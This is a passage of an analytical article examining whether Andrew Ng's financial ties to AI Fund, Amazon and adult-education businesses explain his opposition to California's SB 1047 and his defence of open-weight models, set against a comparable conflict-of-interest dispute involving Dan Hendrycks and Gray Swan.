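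Amazon shareholders voted on 20 May, and every nominee won a majority, according to preliminary results in Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted for all eleven. The result doesn't show how much support the campaign attracted, because a majority could mean 51% or 99%.

### Amazon's interests in Anthropic and open models

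Amazon earns money from AI by designing chips, renting out computing power, selling access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and developing its own models. AWS had sales of $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 28% on a year earlier (Amazon, 2026), or about a fifth of the company's total sales.

Amazon is also a minority shareholder in Anthropic. It had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024 and may have invested more since. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the holding. Ng therefore helps oversee a company that benefits when Anthropic succeeds, even though he has criticized Anthropic in The Batch.

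On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, which Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes as the company's first open-weight model developed in-house. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is intended for programming and other long tasks. In a comparison published by Amazon (2026), it solved 74.2% of the problems in DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.2%. On a private set of programming tasks drawn from Amazon's work, Ergo scored 65.4%, the best result for an open model but well behind the 85.3% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

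Amazon can still make money by giving Ergo away, because a popular free model could bring customers to its computing services. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download the model and run it on their own hardware or pay to use it through Bedrock. Amazon is also testing a much faster version that runs on its newest chips.

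Ergo gives Amazon a direct interest in how governments treat open-weight models. A law that held developers responsible for how others use a downloaded model would now apply to one of Amazon's own products. Restrictions aimed only at open models might help Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, and raise the value of Amazon's stake in it. Rules covering all large models could hurt both companies. Amazon also has an interest in policies that have little to do with models, such as data center permits and limits on chip exports.

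Ng's financial interest in these outcomes is tiny. If Ergo added $10 billion to Amazon's market value, his 5,952 shares would gain about $5,500.

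## Do these ties explain Ng's policy views?

These ties probably don't explain most of Ng's policy views. He dismissed fears of hostile AI before he had most of his current businesses, and the kind of regulation he prefers would fall mainly on companies like the ones he funds. The best case for a link concerns open-weight models, which benefit AI Fund's startups. Ng defended these models in three letters against SB 1047 without mentioning the fund. Few of his critics have raised this point.

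### Who has raised them?

The best-known reply to Ng came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in May 2023. In an interview reported by VentureBeat, Ng had accused large technology companies of stoking fear. Hinton answered on X on 31 October that Ng was treating the risk of extinction as a big-tech conspiracy. In the post, quoted by Business Insider, he said one fact didn't fit this theory: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Elon Musk also disagreed with Ng, telling his followers that the danger lay in "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars" and not in a startup in a garage, according to SiliconANGLE. Neither man mentioned Ng's companies.

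Hinton's reply was also an argument about interests. He had given up a job at Google, one of the companies that Ng said gained from the fear, so Google's interests can't easily explain his warnings. That is good evidence that some of the people giving warnings are sincere, which Ng conceded to the Senate five weeks later, but it doesn't rule out that some companies exaggerate.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. He told Hinton that Hinton was unintentionally helping people who wanted to "put AI research and development under lock and key" to protect their business. LeCun was defending Ng's view of regulation, not his business ties, which nobody had attacked. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, so LeCun's employer also had a stake.

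During the fight over SB 1047, the bill's supporters wrote a good deal about the financial interests of people and companies other than Ng. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of lying about the bill. He added that the firm had recently backed a startup founded by Fei-Fei Li, and that her Fortune article opposing the bill did not mention this. The blogger Scott Alexander repeated the point about Li in Astral Codex Ten and listed the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan among the influential opponents. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, answering Li in Fortune (2024), wrote that companies would not put safety first "when the incentives to prioritize profits are so immense".

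State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, compared the dispute to "Jets vs. Sharks", the rival gangs in West Side Story. At a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he said that big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly". Neither remark was about Ng.

One reason may be how journalists introduced Ng. Fortune called him a former Google Brain founder, and KQED called him a Stanford professor and former Google executive. An opponent of the bill, writing in From the New World, counted him among "mainstream academics". These descriptions were accurate, but Ng had also been running AI Fund, a venture studio, for six years. Anyone who thought Li's investors were worth mentioning had about as much reason to mention AI Fund.

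Ng doesn't appear to have answered the charge that his investments shape his views on regulation, perhaps because hardly anyone has raised it with him. People who have examined his businesses closely had other complaints. The Hacker News critic thought his short courses promoted products, and the groups that campaigned against him at Amazon objected to missing shareholder proposals.

### Did the views come before the businesses?

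In 2015, when he was Baidu's chief scientist and Coursera's chairman, Ng said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He started DeepLearning.AI in 2017 and AI Fund in 2018, and joined Amazon's board in 2024, so none of these three roles can have produced his doubts about killer robots.

Dates are less useful for ruling out business ties as an explanation for his defense of open models. In his November letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng urged governments not to stifle open-source development. He also welcomed French and German objections to the parts of the European Union's AI Act that would burden companies building foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Amazon announced his appointment to its board five months later, on 11 April 2024, according to Fortune's *Amazon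 adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors* (2024). So he did not get these views from Amazon, though Amazon may have liked them when it chose him. AI Fund could have influenced them, however, because it was already almost six years old when he wrote the letter.

The early date of Ng's views also proves less than it seems to, because owning a business can lead someone to keep a view he already held. AI has changed enormously since 2015, and someone with no stake might have changed his mind about the danger. Ng has changed his view on hacking, as his 2026 letter about Anthropic's Mythos model showed, but his view on extinction has barely changed. He wasn't an outsider even in 2015, since he worked at Baidu, which was also developing AI.

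### Who gained from the defeat of SB 1047?

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model known in August 2024. A company that fine-tuned one of these models (trained it further) took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Ng mentioned both figures in Time and said that such amendments had made the bill "less bad".

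AI Fund's startups were well below these thresholds. Its first fund raised $175 million. Split equally among 20 companies, that would have been $8.75 million each, and a company could have spent all of it on fine-tuning and still been exempt. Startups can raise more from other investors, but most of AI Fund's companies build products on existing models and have little reason to spend so much on training.

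Ng answered that the thresholds might not last. In his letter in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, a mid-2024 issue of The Batch, he pointed out that the bill would create a Frontier Model Division run by an unelected board of five. He wrote that it could change the fine-tuning threshold at will, to the point where even small teams had to hire an auditor. The bill's supporters later announced that legislators had eliminated the division, though the opponent in From the New World said that only the name had been removed.

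The more serious risk to AI Fund was indirect. Suppose a startup spends $300,000 a year running an open-weight model, and a closed model would cost it $1 million. If SB 1047 had stopped developers from releasing good open models, 20 such startups would have paid an extra $14 million a year in total, which is a lot for a fund of that size.

The main dispute was whether the bill would have had this effect. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, his first letter about the bill, Ng wrote that developers might be liable if a stranger used their model to do $500 million of damage. He added that no one knew how to stop someone from training the safeguards out of an open model. Lovely argued that opponents were exaggerating, since the bill required "reasonable assurance" from developers and specified that this did not mean certainty. Wiener had also amended the bill to clarify that developers did not need to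 be able to shut down open models.

AI Fund's interest therefore depends on the same prediction as Ng's public argument, that the bill would have driven open models off the market. If that prediction was right, the bill would have hurt his startups and he was right to warn about it; if the bill would not have affected open models, his startups had almost nothing to fear. A critic who says the bill was harmless to open models can't also say that defeating it saved Ng's companies a lot of money, but could still argue that Ng believed a bad prediction because it worried him as an investor.

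Ng's broader principle doesn't suit AI Fund. He wants governments to regulate applications, which are mostly what AI Fund's companies make. In the November 2023 letter, he praised the AI Act for the thoughtful way it assesses software that sorts job applications and requires companies to reduce the risks. Those rules could apply to a recruitment startup, and the same law may cover LearnVector's tutors. If Ng had picked a principle to protect his investments, he would surely have picked a different one. But he has worked much harder to stop laws on models than to pass laws on applications, so the principle hasn't hurt his investments much yet.

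Amazon's interests also matched Ng's position. Ng had just joined Amazon's board, and the company belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. But he had made the same arguments before he joined the board, and he owns too few Amazon shares for the bill to have made a noticeable financial difference to him.

### Has he spoken against his own interests?

It counts in Ng's favor that he kept making the charge after he joined Amazon's board. He had been making it since 2023, and he joined the board only weeks after Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic. When he repeated the charge in September 2026, the latest warnings had started with a former Anthropic researcher. As a director of a company that partly owns Anthropic, Ng had some reason to stay out of the debate.

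Ng's criticism of companies that sell closed models is weak evidence of his independence, because he held so few Amazon shares that he risked almost nothing by speaking up. The criticism also helps the case for open models, in which he has a larger interest. A call for expensive rules on AI tutors would be much stronger evidence.

### Does his forecast about jobs suit his businesses?

In an August 2026 interview, Ng predicted that AI will not cause mass unemployment and told people to learn to use it, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a brief item in a news digest. LearnVector is building tutors to retrain working adults.

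Ng's reassurance about AI fits his business interests, because more fear would not necessarily sell more courses. A 45-year-old accountant deciding whether to pay for an AI tutor has no reason to study if she thinks AI will soon do all accounting, or if she thinks it will change nothing. She pays if she expects accountants who use AI to keep their jobs and the others to struggle. Ng forecasts roughly that, and no other forecast would be better for Coursera, DeepLearning.AI and LearnVector.

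Ng's business interests match his views on jobs more closely than they matched his position on SB 1047. He published his letter about jobs two months before Coursera agreed to invest in LearnVector, but he has had a stake in adult education since 2012, so the timing doesn't show that his views are independent of his interests. Still, his beliefs may have led to the businesses, since someone who thinks people can keep up with technology by studying is likely to start companies that teach them. Ng has spent much of his career on that idea, which suggests that he means it, though he could still be wrong about employment.

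### What has The Batch disclosed?

Two of Ng's letters and three complete issues of The Batch, from November 2023 to mid-2025, give some idea of the newsletter's practice. They include all three letters against SB 1047 discussed here, two stories about Amazon and several items about Anthropic. None of the news stories is about Coursera, and all five pieces predate LearnVector. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the newsletter as a whole.

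| Item | Ng's tie | Disclosed with the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Course made with WhyLabs, 2023 | AI Fund owns part of WhyLabs | Yes |
| Three letters against SB 1047, 2024 | He runs AI Fund | No |
| Amazon hires most of the startup Adept's staff, 2024 | Amazon director | Yes |
| New feature in Anthropic's Claude, 2024 | Amazon owns part of Anthropic | No |
| Amazon's data centers for Anthropic, 2025 | Amazon director | Yes |
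| Ng's praise for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2025 | Amazon owns part of Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's research on how models reason, 2025 | Amazon owns part of Anthropic | No |

In this sample, the editors disclosed Ng's seat on Amazon's board when a story was about Amazon but not when it was only about Anthropic. Readers who finished an issue could still work out his connection to Anthropic. In The Batch's *Amazon’s $100 Billion Bet, Meta’s Sensor-Packed Glasses, Anthropic’s Reason-Free Reasoning*, Ng's letter called Claude Code "my favorite dev tool right now", and the first news story after it disclosed both his board seat and Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic. The missing disclosures are a minor lapse because his own financial interest in Anthropic is so small.

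The omission of AI Fund from the SB 1047 letters matters more, because Ng was asking readers to speak out against a bill that might have hurt the fund's companies while he was running the fund. His article in Time ended with a note that named AI Fund, and each letter could easily have ended with a similar one. He wasn't hiding the fund, since the mid-2024 issue advertised jobs there under the heading "Work With Andrew Ng", but readers couldn't learn from the advertisement that the fund had something at stake in the bill.

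Ng celebrated the veto in his letter in the 2 October 2024 issue of The Batch, *Llama Goes Multimodal, Pros Embrace Generative Video, Military AI Guidelines*. He credited the "legendary investors" Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, among others. Botha was then the head of Sequoia, an investor in AI Fund, but Ng didn't mention the connection. He also complained that some people still had "incentives to pass bad laws".

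### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

Opponents of SB 1047 had already made a public issue of a conflict of interest involving one of the bill's supporters. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing and securing AI models and that launched publicly in July 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. In Pirate Wires, Brandon Gorrell wrote that Hendrycks could profit from a market his own bill would create.

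Hendrycks first replied that the auditors would only check whether companies had done what they said, much as an accounting firm does, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Gorrell called this unclear "at best". He thought that such an auditor would still need test results, and that developers could get them from Shade, a Gray Swan product.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Alexander valued the shares at about $20 million. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks went on to advise the data company Scale AI for $12 a year and no equity.

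Hendrycks had a more direct conflict of interest than Ng. He had helped shape a bill that might have sent customers to Gray Swan, a company he partly owned, whereas Ng stood to gain only through the supply of open models to a range of startups. But Hendrycks got rid of his stake and kept supporting the bill after he could no longer profit from it through the company. That is some evidence that money wasn't his reason, although he could hardly have changed sides mid-campaign.

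Ng could not easily do the same, because leaving a firm he founded and runs is harder than giving up shares in one startup. He could, however, have disclosed his ties in one sentence.

### Can either side use the argument?

Ng's theory about companies' motives doesn't fit SB 1047 well. He wrote in Time that some makers of proprietary models had "lobbied intensely for regulations to kneecap" open-source competitors. Yet OpenAI and Google, two of the largest makers of proprietary models, opposed the bill, as did Meta. Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic became more favorable after Wiener amended it. Ng could reply that a company may talk up the dangers of AI in general and still fight a particular law that would cost it money. But then a company's warnings don't reliably indicate which laws it wants.

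Other opponents also attacked the supporters' motives. When someone listed the groups behind SB 1047 that had links to effective altruism (EA), a charitable movement with many donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction, Garry Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." Lovely accused the bill's opponents of self-interest, writing that "AI's capitalists" were defending their material interests.

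If a financial stake discredits an opinion, readers will have to ignore nearly everybody in this debate, including Ng, Li, LeCun, Andreessen, Musk and Anthropic. Ng can't fairly tell readers to distrust Anthropic's warnings because it sells closed models and expect them to overlook his own investments in companies that benefit from open ones. The bill's supporters also can't fairly treat Li's investors as a scandal and dismiss the questions about Gray Swan as the work of "trolls", as Alexander did.

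Both sides could consistently make the more modest demand that people who campaign for or against a law say what they stand to gain from it. Hendrycks met that standard late and under pressure, and then went beyond it. Ng disclosed his interests in Time, except for Amazon, but not in his letters to subscribers.
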